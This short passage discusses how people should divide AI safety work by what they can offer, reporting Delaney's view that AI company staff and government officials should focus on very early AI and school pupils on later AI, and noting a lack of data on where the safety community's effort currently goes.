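The work each person should do depends on what they can offer, even if everyone agrees about the probabilities. Delaney would have staff at leading AI companies and people in key government posts concentrate on very early AI, and school pupils on later AI. Delaney would also like to know how much of the safety community's effort currently goes to each possibility. Without that information, newcomers can't tell how many people have already followed the same advice.
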